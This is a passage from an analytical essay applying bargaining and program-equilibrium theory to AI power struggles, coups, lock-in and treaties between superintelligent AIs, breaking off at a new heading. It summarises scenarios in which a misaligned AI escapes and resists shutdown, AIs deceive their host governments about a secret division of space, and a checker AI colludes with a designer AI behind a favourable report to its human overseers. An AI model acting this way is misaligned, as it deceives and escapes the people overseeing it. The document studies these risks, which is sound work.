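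The last division is open to the same treatment as the second, since A can now tempt B or C with a better offer. No division escapes this. The core of a game is the set of divisions that no group of players can improve on by acting together. Any two insiders can vote themselves the whole prize, so in a core division every pair must already have at least 1 between them:

*a* + *b* ≥ 1, *a* + *c* ≥ 1 and *b* + *c* ≥ 1

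where *a*, *b* and *c* are the three shares. Adding these up gives 2(*a* + *b* + *c*) ≥ 3, so the shares would have to total at least 1.5. The prize is only 1, and the core is therefore empty.

Any of these divisions can still be a Nash equilibrium, because one insider's vote changes nothing if the other two vote to keep the present division. But none is stable against joint deviation, since two insiders can vote together for a division that gives both of them more. Outsiders facing a singleton, by contrast, can't gain even by joining forces.

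A division can last even when the core is empty. A, with half the prize, might refuse C's offer of 0.6 for fear that B would then win C over and leave A with nothing. The danger of plotting can also deter it. If each plotter loses *k* in the struggle, an equal division is safe once *k* reaches 1/6, because two plotters who already have two thirds would gain one third and lose at least as much. More unequal divisions are safe only if *k* is larger. The division 1/2, 1/2, 0 requires a *k* of at least 1/4, and a division that gives one insider everything requires at least 1/2.

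### Freezing the first division

A superintelligent AI could make plotting hopeless if the insiders instructed it to enforce their first agreement and ignore any later majority. Changing the division would then require everyone's consent, and nobody would consent to a smaller share. Under that rule every division is in the core, including one that leaves two of the insiders with nothing.

The three insiders then struggle over the vote on the AI's instructions. Suppose the AI will enforce the first division that wins a majority, each proposer is chosen at random, and delay doesn't reduce what there is to divide. An insider who votes no can expect a third on average, since all three are in the same position. A proposer can therefore win one vote by offering a third, and keep two thirds. The other insider permanently gets nothing because of the random order of proposals.

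The security arrangements for changing the AI's instructions later would settle who rules. If A alone holds the password, and a change needs A's consent and one other vote, the core contains exactly one division, in which A gets everything. If B had any share, A and C could take it and split it between them. If the password is split among all three, every change again needs everyone's consent.

More intelligence would not help the AI find a division that no majority wants to overturn, because none exists. Fearon makes a similar point about Arrow's theorem, which proves that no method of combining individual preferences into a collective choice can meet a short list of modest conditions. An AI can still enforce an answer to such a problem, even though no answer satisfies every condition.

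### Rulers who need no helpers

Rulers have long needed soldiers, police officers and officials to carry out their orders, and any of these people might refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this check by doing their work. A head of state, a military officer or the head of an AI project might openly build up an AI workforce loyal to one leader, or have a secret loyalty trained into systems that other people then adopt. Exclusive access to the best AI for planning, hacking and weapons design might also be enough to seize power.

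The number of people needed for a coup has protected governments, just as the number of warheads an attacker must destroy protects an arsenal. If a coup needs a thousand people and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is about one in 23,000. If it needs only twenty, the chance is 82%. A thousand copies of one AI model offer much less protection than a thousand people because the copies have the same training and will tend to make the same choice. If the model has a 1% chance of refusing, the chance that all thousand copies cooperate is about 99%.

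The same fact makes a remedy possible, because a model that reliably refuses to help with a coup would refuse in every copy. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to write rules against assisting coups into AI systems, audit the systems for hidden loyalties, and give several independent bodies access to the most powerful capabilities. Using models from different developers would also help, since a plotter would have to corrupt each of them separately. These measures have to be in place early, because a leader who already commands a loyal AI workforce has little reason to accept an audit of it.

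### How long could it last?

*What is lock-in?* describes a feature of the world as locked in if it will very probably persist for a very long time. The essay also collects definitions, including one from the physicist Jess Riedel, building on Bostrom's idea, in which an AGI singleton's values are locked in if they never change.

Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. Past regimes ended because rulers died, successors wanted something else, subjects rebelled or foreigners invaded. AI systems don't have to age, and a new copy can start with exactly the same values as the old one. Their owner can store a description of those values in many places, regularly compare the stored versions and repair any that have changed.

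Such repair can be very effective. Suppose a record has 21 copies, each with a 1% chance of corruption per year, and a yearly check restores every copy to the majority version. The record is lost only if at least 11 copies are corrupted in the same year. The chance of that in any given year is about 3 in 100 million billion, so the risk over a billion years is roughly one in 30 million.

The argument has demanding conditions. Somebody must know how to build AI that reliably pursues chosen values, and the institution must be strong enough to defeat both rebels and outside attackers and must not want to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in would be feasible under these conditions, not that it will happen.

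The billion-year figure also assumes that the copies fail independently, but a mistake in the original design would be in every copy. If there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that something corrupts every copy at once, the institution has only a 37% chance of lasting a million years and practically none of lasting a billion. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, the combined yearly chance of all such events must be below about one in 10 million. Nobody has observed any institution for long enough to estimate risks that small.

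Even a perfectly copied text can be ambiguous. A rule written this century about "persons" or "consent" would need interpretation once people could copy their minds or edit their own desires. The institution could consult a stored copy of the original AI, but that copy might have no good answer to a question its makers never imagined. The institution could also ban any line of thought that might alter its values, including most of philosophy. But new technologies tend to raise philosophical questions about how to use them, so a ban might hold back technology as well. With no rivals left on Earth, the institution could perhaps accept that, but it might be at a disadvantage if it ever met an alien civilisation.

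Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, lists lock-in among the weakest parts of the case that this century could shape the very long-term future. He calls the original treatment of lock-in hand-wavy and notes that no in-depth technical report supported it. Bostrom says only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies could suppress every internal challenge. He also expects that wider use of cryptography could make some centralised singletons harder to form.

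The outcome would be important even if it didn't last billions of years. A regime that lasted five hundred years because its police never tired and its ruler never died would be unprecedented, and the objections to extreme lock-in do little to rule it out.

### If the AI does not obey

Whoever appears to have won lasting power may not actually hold it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a decisive strategic advantage requires someone to stay in control of the AI, and that a sudden acceleration would make this harder. People could lose control without any AI rebelling, if competition pushed companies and governments to hand over one decision after another to machines that each followed instructions. Rendall and colleagues warn that an escaped superintelligence might itself rule a world that no longer had independent states.

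Using AI to seize power makes losing control of the AI more likely. A participant in an online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that people who attempt such a coup must trust their AI to carry it out, and can't easily use other people to keep the AI under control. The officials the AI replaced could have refused the ruler's orders, but they could also have noticed if the AI disobeyed.

This gives even a selfish insider a reason to share power. Suppose that ruling alone is worth 1, an equal share is worth 1/3, and losing everything to the AI is worth −1. Taking over alone is better only if the AI is more than two-thirds likely to be loyal. If losing control is worth −5, that threshold rises to about 89%. An insider should find it hard to be that confident, because an AI that planned to take over would have a strong reason to behave loyally until the coup was complete.

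Outsiders would find it no easier to resist a disobedient AI than to resist a human ruler who commanded an obedient one. But if several projects lost control of their systems at about the same time, each system might be too weak to rule alone and would have to fight or bargain with the others.

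## A treaty negotiated by superintelligent AIs

If no AI is strong enough to rule alone, several might agree to divide the world between them. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), three AIs do this and then design a fourth to enforce the agreement. The scenario is fiction, written to explore what could happen if several American companies reach advanced AI at nearly the same time and a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend, resists shutdown.

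### The same treaty in three stories

By December 2027 in the story, the United States relies on an AI called Elara-3, which shares its goals. Two other AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, are misaligned. Agent-4 has escaped from an American company and now runs in more than a dozen countries, and Deep-2 is China's leading model. They secretly cooperate and have gained access to conventional and biological weapons, but they would probably lose a war against the United States and Elara-3. They therefore offer to leave Earth to Elara-3 if it shares the rest of the universe with them.

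The three AIs agree that Deep-2 will get 50% of space, Agent-4 will get 25%, and Elara-3 will hold the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. They also propose a public arms-control treaty that limits AI development and design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both the treaty and the secret division of space. Elara-3 reports everything to the White House, which accepts. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host governments only about the public treaty.

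Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, had already used Consensus-1 in both endings of an earlier scenario, which is also fiction.

| Story | Parties to the real deal | What Consensus-1 does | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Two misaligned AIs, one American and one Chinese | Pursues a mixture of both AIs' goals | It kills them in 2030 |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | An aligned American AI and a misaligned Chinese one | Enforces a division of space, with most of it going to the American side | Most prosper under a world government that the United States controls |
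| 2026 scenario | One aligned AI and two misaligned ones | Enforces the 50/25/25 division | Much the same, but they lose three quarters of space |

In the race ending, the two AIs persuade their governments to arm against each other, then propose to replace themselves with a single successor, Consensus-1, that will supposedly want both countries to flourish. It actually inherits the two AIs' goals, and after making people rich for a while, it kills them because they are in the way of its factories. Consensus-1 is a ruler in that story, whereas in the other two it is more like a judge with the power to enforce its own decisions.

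None of this is evidence that real AIs would bargain like this. The 2026 scenario's main author finds it hard to say whether the deal would hold or collapse into world war, and chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model. The author also tried an ending without Consensus-1 and one in which it enforced a treaty that served the interests of many nations. Both had problems, and the author isn't sure whether this reveals something about the world or only a lack of imagination. Kokotajlo finds the sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, but takes it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the exercises the group runs. But the stories make definite assumptions about who would accept what, and these can be tested with bargaining theory.

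### Which deals beat a war

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies Fearon's account of war to conflict between people and AIs of roughly human-level power. As in that account, both sides can avoid the losses of fighting by peacefully dividing what they dispute.

Suppose A and B are contesting a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the war would destroy 20% of the prize, and the winner would take the rest. War is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. A will accept any share above 0.48. B will accept any share above 0.32, which leaves less than 0.68 for A. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68 to war.

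In general, if A wins with probability *p* and war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, the range runs from *p*(1 − *d*) to *p*(1 − *d*) + *d*. Its width is *d*, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

It also leaves more to argue about. Suppose that each side names the share it wants, and they fight if the two demands add up to more than 1. Every division in the range is then a Nash equilibrium. If B demands 0.5, for example, A does best to demand 0.5 too. A would get less if it demanded less, and it would start a war worth 0.48 to it if it demanded more. The same reasoning applies if A's share is 0.55 or 0.65, so the two sides face a problem of equilibrium selection.

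John Nash proposed a rule for such cases in 1950, now called the Nash bargaining solution. (It is distinct from Nash equilibrium.) It picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting:

(*x* − 0.48) × (0.68 − *x*)

where *x* is A's share. The product is largest at *x* = 0.58, where each side gains 0.10. Nash derived the rule from a few conditions. The outcome must be Pareto-optimal, players in identical positions must get the same, and the units in which each player measures its payoffs must make no difference. In addition, removing options that the players would not have chosen must not change the result. These conditions are reasonable for an arbitrator to adopt, but nothing forces two hostile parties to accept them.

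### Why the weaker AIs get three quarters

Shortly before the talks, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. If we treat them as one party and again assume that war would destroy 20% of the prize, war is worth 8% of the prize to them and 72% to Elara-3. They should therefore get between 8% and 28% of space. The Nash bargaining solution gives them 18%, but in the story they get 75%.

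The AI Futures Project attributes this partly to attitudes to risk. Elara-3 is cautious, like the people it represents, and would rather settle for a smaller share than risk losing everything. Agent-4 and Deep-2 expect the United States to overtake them if they do nothing, and think the prize is large enough to justify a gamble.

But caution alone explains little of the gap. Suppose Elara-3 values a share of space by its square root, so that a quarter of space is worth half as much to it as the whole. The Nash solution then gives the other two about 22% instead of 18%. Elara-3 is so likely to win that even a fairly cautious negotiator in its position wouldn't give up much more.

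The deaths a war would cause make a much bigger difference. Suppose Elara-3 considers them as bad as losing a share *h* of space, while Agent-4 and Deep-2 don't mind them at all. The Nash solution now gives the pair 0.18 + *h*/2, which reaches 0.75 when *h* is 1.14. To reach that level, Elara-3 would have to regard these deaths as slightly worse than losing all of space, which is believable for an AI that cares about the several billion people who might die.

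The division is also less one-sided than it looks, because Agent-4 and Deep-2 have little interest in Earth. If Americans value Earth as much as the rest of the universe combined, they keep five eighths of what they value.

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, by contrast, the stronger side gets most of space. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the AIs divide it by something close to a game-theoretic calculation. But such a calculation can favour either side, because the result depends on how much each side would suffer in a war as well as on who would win.

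This gives a weak party a reason to acquire weapons even if it never expects to win with them. In the example, each additional 0.1 of harm that Agent-4 and Deep-2 can threaten gets them another 5% of space. A government could also be tempted to build a negotiator that appears indifferent to casualties, because such a negotiator might get better terms.

### Merging goals instead of dividing space

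Scott Alexander has described another way for superintelligences to avoid a war, the "values handshake". Two AIs replace themselves with a single successor that pursues both their goals, weighted by their relative strength. If an AI that wants paperclips has a 60% chance of defeating one that wants thumbtacks, the successor pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Using the earlier example of a war, the paperclip AI gets 0.6 from merging instead of 0.48 from fighting, and the thumbtack AI gets 0.4 instead of 0.32.

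Two AIs can do better by merging than by dividing territory. Suppose one region of space yields three paperclips or one thumbtack per unit of effort, and another yields one paperclip or three thumbtacks. If two equally strong AIs, one making paperclips and the other thumbtacks, each take half of both regions, each averages two items per unit of effort instead of the three it could get by specialising in one region. A single successor would use each region for what it produces best without having to arrange trades, and it could face outsiders as one power.

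Two AIs that build a joint successor need to agree on the formula that combines their goals as well as the weights. If paperclips and thumbtacks take the same resources to make, a successor built to maximise 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks would make only paperclips, because each one counts for more, and the AI that wanted thumbtacks would get nothing. To get a 60–40 split, the AIs could have the successor maximise paperclips^0.6 × thumbtacks^0.4 instead.

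Wei Dai, a computer engineer, has argued that AIs could coordinate with far less effort than people do by merging in this way. People in a large company put much of their effort into supervision, internal politics and paperwork, because they want different things and can't bind themselves to a common aim. AIs could jointly build a successor with a compromise goal, check it, and hand over their resources at once. Dai adds that competition would favour AIs that can do this.

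Dai also argues that if people can shut an AI down or change its goals, it can't easily merge with an AI that nobody can change, because people could stop it from keeping its side of the bargain. An AI that stays under human control may therefore be a less attractive partner.

The economist Robin Hanson was unconvinced, and pointed out that even agents with the same values can coordinate badly, because they may not know what the others know or intend to do. Some kinds of cooperation might also be harder for AIs than for people, since a program that breaks a contract may be able to escape punishment by copying itself to another country, which a person can't do.

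### Would people be part of the deal?

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals living alongside humanity. He thinks the natural equilibrium is for them to cooperate with one another but not with us. The AIs could reason about each other's code well enough to know which promises would hold. Because people couldn't do this, a superintelligence would gain little by making them a promise that depended on their understanding it.

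If this is right, people can't stay safe by setting AIs against each other. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that designs tiny machines and another that checks the designs for danger. The designer could hide a new superintelligence in its design, built to divide the universe between the two AIs. The checker would recognise this and approve the design, which would be a joint deviation by the two AIs, but the people using the checker would see only a favourable report.

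Yudkowsky does not derive the equilibrium from a model, but the bargaining range shows what it would require. Suppose the AIs together would have a 99% chance of defeating humanity, and the war would destroy 1% of the prize. People could then expect between about 1% and 2% of the prize in a peaceful division, which would still be an enormous amount of space. But if people's chance of winning later fell to zero, the AIs could take even that back. Goldstein leaves such lopsided conflicts out of the analysis, comparing them to people stepping on anthills.

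People are in a stronger position in the 2026 scenario than in Yudkowsky's, because the United States has most of the world's computing power and Elara-3 is on its side. None of Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences acts for humanity. If one did, people would not need to understand the others, since their own AI could negotiate for them, but they would still have to know that it was loyal. In the 2026 scenario, the government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other, and the results are ambiguous because Agent-4 is good at casting doubt on them.

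### What could prevent an agreement

Alexander's version of the handshake supposes that both AIs know and agree on who would win, but a deal is possible even if their estimates differ somewhat. If war would destroy 20% of the prize and each side puts its own chance of winning at 60%, war is worth 0.48 of the prize to each, so they can still agree on a division. At 65% each, war is worth 0.52 to each, and no division satisfies both. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common between people and AIs, because AI abilities are hard to measure and the two have never fought. People may also be overconfident. If they are certain of victory, they will offer an AI at most 0.2, and an AI that thinks it has more than a 25% chance of winning will refuse.

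Even when one side knows the odds, it may not be able to convince the other. Suppose B can make only one offer and thinks A is equally likely to be strong, with a 60% chance of winning, or weak, with a 30% chance. War is worth 0.48 to a strong A and 0.24 to a weak one. An offer of 0.48 would satisfy either type and leave B with 0.52. An offer of 0.24 would satisfy only a weak A, so B would get 0.76 half the time and a war worth 0.32 the other half, for an average of 0.54. B therefore makes the lower offer, despite the 50% chance of war. A strong A can't change this by saying it is strong, because a weak A would say the same thing.

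A could show B its weapons, but that may make them easier to destroy. One reader of the 2026 scenario told the AI Futures Project that Agent-4 and Deep-2 have to prove their strength to Elara-3 while hiding the weapons that make them strong. Greater intelligence would help with both bluffing and detecting bluffs, so bluffing would not obviously disappear among superintelligences, though it might if they could inspect each other's code.

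They could also know everything about each other and still disagree about what is fair. In the original example, A might demand 0.6 because that is its chance of winning. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* suggests that settlements should roughly follow military strength. B might insist on an equal split of 0.5 each. Either division would be better for both than war, but the two demands add up to 1.1, which is more than there is to divide.

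People usually back down from such demands, but AIs might be able to make theirs irrevocable. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni describes AIs that can bind themselves before they negotiate. Each has a reason to commit early, so that the other must adapt, and may even refuse to learn what the other has committed to, to avoid being pressured by it. If both do this, they can commit to incompatible demands and end up in a conflict that neither wanted. DiGiovanni therefore doesn't assume that the AIs will reach a Nash equilibrium. Although the ability to make credible commitments solves the problem of trust, it can worsen the problem of incompatible demands.

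One remedy is to make failed bargaining less destructive. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), proposes changes to bargaining strategies that leave every party better off whatever its original strategy was, without requiring the parties to agree on what is fair. For example, A and B might arrange that if their demands clash, they will hold a lottery that A wins with probability 0.6. A clash would then be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, instead of the 0.48 and 0.32 they would expect from a war. But A, which would have accepted 0.58 to avoid a war, would now refuse it because the lottery is worth more, and B would be worse off. The arrangement helps both only if each makes the same demands it would have made if a clash meant war, and DiGiovanni warns that AIs or their controllers might refuse such terms or make them impossible.

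A merger would also be difficult because the AIs may not know exactly what they want. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* has a jumble of conflicting drives and can't tell which are its real goals. It avoids the question by building a successor to make the world safe for Agent-4. That works when a single AI is designing its own successor, but a rival could hardly agree to a 60–40 mixture of its own goals and goals that nobody can write down. Dai replies that AIs whose goals can be cleanly separated from the rest of their minds would merge and outcompete those whose goals can't. That may be true in the long run, but it would not help the first AIs that had to negotiate.

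Finally, the enforcer may not do what its designers intended. In the 2026 scenario, the AIs are fairly but not completely sure that they have built the division of space into Consensus-1's goals. Suppose A is to get 0.58 of the prize, and both sides get nothing if the enforcer fails. A should sign only if the enforcer is at least 83% likely to work. If it is less than 80% likely to work, no division beats war for both sides, because the enforcer would waste more of the prize on average than fighting would. Agent-4 and Deep-2 can tolerate much more doubt because war is worth only 0.08 to them. A promise of 75% of space is a better bet even if Consensus-1 is only 11% likely to honour it.

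### For whom is the treaty an equilibrium?

At first, Agent-4 and Deep-2 cooperate without an enforcer because neither can seize power alone, though each would betray the other if it could. This wouldn't work for the larger deal with Elara-3, which is improving quickly and will soon be able to defeat them both, like the rising state in Fearon's model. By the time Elara-3 had to hand over most of space, the other two couldn't rely on its promise to do so. Consensus-1 solves this by becoming more powerful than any of the three.

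The dangerous period comes before Consensus-1 is in charge. The AIs expect to need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. For the first few months, the signatories enforce the treaty by shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cutting the fast connections between the remaining chips. Then they gradually bring the large data centres back online, fitted with devices that let auditors confirm nobody is training AI there. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, both countries replace their chips at the same pace, so that neither can gain by stopping halfway. The countries don't have to find every old chip, because once a large majority of chips run Consensus-1, a country that wanted to attack the other would first have to defeat its own machines.

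After that, the treaty is an equilibrium for the AIs because none of them can gain by breaking it alone. Agent-4 and Deep-2 also can't gain by breaking it together.

The American government's position is less secure. It knows the real terms, and accepting them is its best move if Elara-3 has described the alternatives honestly. But by accepting, it gives up the power to change its mind. In *AI 2027*, the treaty takes priority over any later orders to Consensus-1 and any attempt to retrain it. Otherwise Washington could reprogram the enforcer, and the other side would not trust it. The deal moves the American leaders from controlling a powerful AI to benefiting from one they don't control.

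Signing serves the Chinese leaders' interests only if the treaty is what they believe it is. In the 2026 scenario they lose power years later, when they discover that Deep-2 and Agent-4 have betrayed them. The AI Futures Project says such leaders sign because they think the treaty is much narrower than it is, they are far less intelligent than the AIs deceiving them, and they have few alternatives except war. The same reader also objects that other countries ought to wonder why the United States is giving up its lead. If they did, and guessed the truth, some might prefer to fight while they still could.

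Once Consensus-1 is running, they no longer have that choice. Submitting is then everyone's best reply, in the same weak sense as under a singleton, whether or not the treaty was good for them. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the agreement is a compromise among the AIs alone, and people keep cooperating because every week without treachery makes them more trusting. The AIs have better grounds for trusting Consensus-1 because they designed it.

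## Programs that read each other's code

Consensus-1 can enforce promises because it is stronger than the parties that made them. The parties might not need an enforcer if each could read the software that will make its rival's decisions. This is why Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences can rely on one another's promises. Game theorists have worked out much of the mathematics of this idea.

Suppose A and B face a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both pause and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival gets 0. In a program game, they submit computer programs to choose for them. Each program receives the text of the other, then cooperates (pauses) or defects (races). A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different one. *Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced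 the concept, building on von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

The players still meet only once, but the usual argument for defecting no longer works. That argument assumes that A's choice has no effect on B's. In a program game, if A switches to a program that defects, the text that B's program reads also changes.

### Cooperating with a copy

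Tennenholtz's example, now usually called CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's CliqueBot defects, so A gets 1 at most. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since two programs that always defect are best replies to each other.

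CliqueBot is fragile, because an extra space or a renamed variable in the other program makes it defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give the example of two charitable funds run by AI. Each fund's software would probably contain code about its own causes, so the two programs would never match even if both funds wanted to cooperate. Two countries' AI systems would differ far more. Even if one country had stolen the other's model, it would give the model different instructions.

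### Cooperating on proof

A sturdier program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies one such program, DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot searches all proofs of up to *k* characters for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

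DupocBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, provided that *k* is large enough for the proof to fit. If the rules of proof are sound, no false statement can be proved, so DupocBot defects against a program that always defects. It cooperates only after finding a proof that the other program will cooperate, so no opponent can exploit it to get the 4 that comes from defecting against a cooperator.

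When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, each copy will cooperate only if it can first prove that the other will, so each one's choice depends on the other's. Both still find a proof and cooperate if *k* is large enough, because of a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By Löb's theorem, if we can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then we can prove the statement itself.

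Let *P* be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". If a short enough proof of *P* exists, the program's search will find it and the program will cooperate, which makes *P* true. We can therefore prove from the code that if *P* is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, *P* is then provable, so both copies find a proof and cooperate.

The theorem has a short proof. Let *L* be the sentence "if *L* is provable, then *P* is true". Suppose that *L* has a proof. Then we can also prove that *L* is provable, and combining the two proves *P*. We already know that *P* is true if it is provable. So if *L* is provable, *P* is true. This is *L* itself, so we have proved *L*, and *P* follows. When proofs have a length limit, every step must fit within it, which is why *k* must be large.

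Two DupocBots are a program equilibrium. Each player gets 3, and since no program can exploit DupocBot, switching to another program can't bring more.

Critch and colleagues also describe DupocBot's mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. By the same reasoning as before, two CupodBots prove that they will defect, and so they do, even though CupodBot seems more trusting than DupocBot. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when the two kinds meet. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, showed that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns DupocBot into CupodBot and every valid proof into another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite choices. DupocBot must be the one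 that defects, because nobody can exploit it. A government that chose its software by how friendly the code looked could easily choose badly.

Searching for proofs is also extremely slow. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a faster program that cooperates with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, but each level has a 1% chance of ending the chain. The chain therefore ends after about a hundred levels on average, and both programs always cooperate. A player who instead submits a program that always defects gets only 1.03. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) points out that programs like this respond the same way to any two opponents that behave identically, which CliqueBot doesn't.

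### Too many equilibria

Mutual cooperation is only one of the outcomes that transparency can sustain. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games, showing that any payoffs that satisfy two conditions can result from a program equilibrium, even if the players play only once. The players must be able to produce those payoffs by some choice of strategies, which may include randomising, and each player must get at least as much as they could guarantee themselves whatever the other did. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2009) extended the result to general programs whose payoffs shrink the longer they compute.

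The proof adapts CliqueBot. Both players submit a program that carries out an agreed plan if the other program is a copy and punishes the other player if it isn't. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee 1 by defecting, so any plan that gives both players at least 1 will hold. Suppose the plan is that A always cooperates and B cooperates only half the time. A then gets 1.5 on average and B gets 3.5. A has no reason to switch, because any other program would bring A at most 1. Other plans could raise B's average to as much as 3.67, which would leave A with 1, or favor A by the same amount.

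Transparency takes this game from one equilibrium, which is bad for both players, to infinitely many, and the players disagree about which is best. If A submits the program for the equal plan and B submits the one for the lopsided plan, the texts don't match, so both programs punish and each player gets 1. CliqueBot and DupocBot also defect against each other, although both were designed to make cooperation safe. The players therefore face a problem of equilibrium selection, much like the AIs dividing up space.

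### The race to commit first

So far both players have submitted their programs at the same time. If B can publish its program first and make it impossible to change, B can choose the equilibrium. Suppose B's program cooperates 40% of the time with a program that always cooperates, and never with any other. A's best reply is to submit a program that always cooperates, which gives A 1.2 and B 3.6. A would have preferred to do the same to B, so both have a reason to publish first.

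Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes this as a danger for AI systems that choose actions purely by their consequences. Such a system gives in to a credible threat when resisting would be worse, and makes threats when it expects others to give in. In the game of chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. Being "first" means binding yourself before you learn what the other player has done, more than acting earlier in time. If DiGiovanni's bargaining AIs refuse to learn each other's commitments, they are trying to be first in this sense.

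In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. One defines a fair share by the Nash bargaining solution. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Years later they meet and fight an all-out war. The two rules can give similar splits. Suppose A's utility is proportional to its share of the prize, B's is the square root of its share, and both get nothing if they fight. The Nash solution gives A 66.7% of the prize and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 61.8%. If A insists on the first and B on the second, they fight over about 5% of the prize and both lose all of it.

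Even a superintelligence might not avoid this, according to Kokotajlo, because the race rewards AIs for committing before they have thought enough, so they may not yet be very wise when they do it. An AI can also commit to something devastating much more easily than a person can, since it only has to alter its code. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, argued the opposite, but within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author still thinks the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between two demands from growing into a disaster, which would cover the case above. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is serious, and nobody has shown that it is unavoidable. But I don't think greater intelligence alone removes it, because the incentive to commit early is strongest against an opponent who is clever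 enough to notice the commitment and adapt.

### Improving the game without settling it

DiGiovanni's proposed safe Pareto improvements for bargaining AIs develop an idea that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. The players agree in advance to replace their game with another that has the same strategic structure but is better for everyone, or at least no worse, however they play it.

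*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of chicken. A and B each dare or swerve, with the payoffs shown in the middle column below. B can also concede completely, which gives A 8 and B 0. B would never do this unprompted, because swerving is always better for B, but conceding produces a higher combined payoff than any other outcome.

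| Choices | Original payoffs (A, B) | New payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the new game, A and B each write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and reveal their answers at the same time, having already committed to act on the result. If A wrote "dare" and B wrote "swerve", B concedes and A pays B 3, leaving A with 5 and B with 3. If both wrote "dare", they hold a lottery in which they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2.

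Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, which leaves the players' incentives unchanged. In both games, a player should dare only if the chance that the other will dare is below one in six. A player who expected to win the old game can therefore expect to win the new one. This holds even if both expected to win, so they can both sign without settling who is right. Agreeing never to crash would have made writing "dare" less risky, and both would have done it more often. The lottery between A and B in the previous section also changed the incentives, because it made a clash less harmful and left everything else the same.

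This is only a partial answer to commitment races. A clash is as likely as before, though less harmful. Each player must also believe that its rival will treat the new game exactly like the old one. And a game can have many safe Pareto improvements, so the players may argue about which to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested the idea on 50,000 randomly generated games of each of seven sizes. Allowing payments between the players made these improvements much more common and more valuable, but it also tended to make it harder to agree on one.

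They also describe a version in which the crash never happens. The players always act peacefully, but if both write "dare" they must pay an outsider enough to leave them as badly off as a crash would. They sell the right to this payment beforehand and keep the proceeds. Two companies might be able to do this, but two states on the verge of war over superintelligence would struggle to find an outsider who could receive a payment that large.

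Programs that read each other's code could include such an arrangement from the start. In DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), each program has its usual strategy and a rule for "renegotiation". If both programs have the rule and their usual strategies would clash, they switch to an outcome that is better for both. A player can add the rule without giving up its opening demand, so the rule is easier to accept than a compromise.

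### Language models as players

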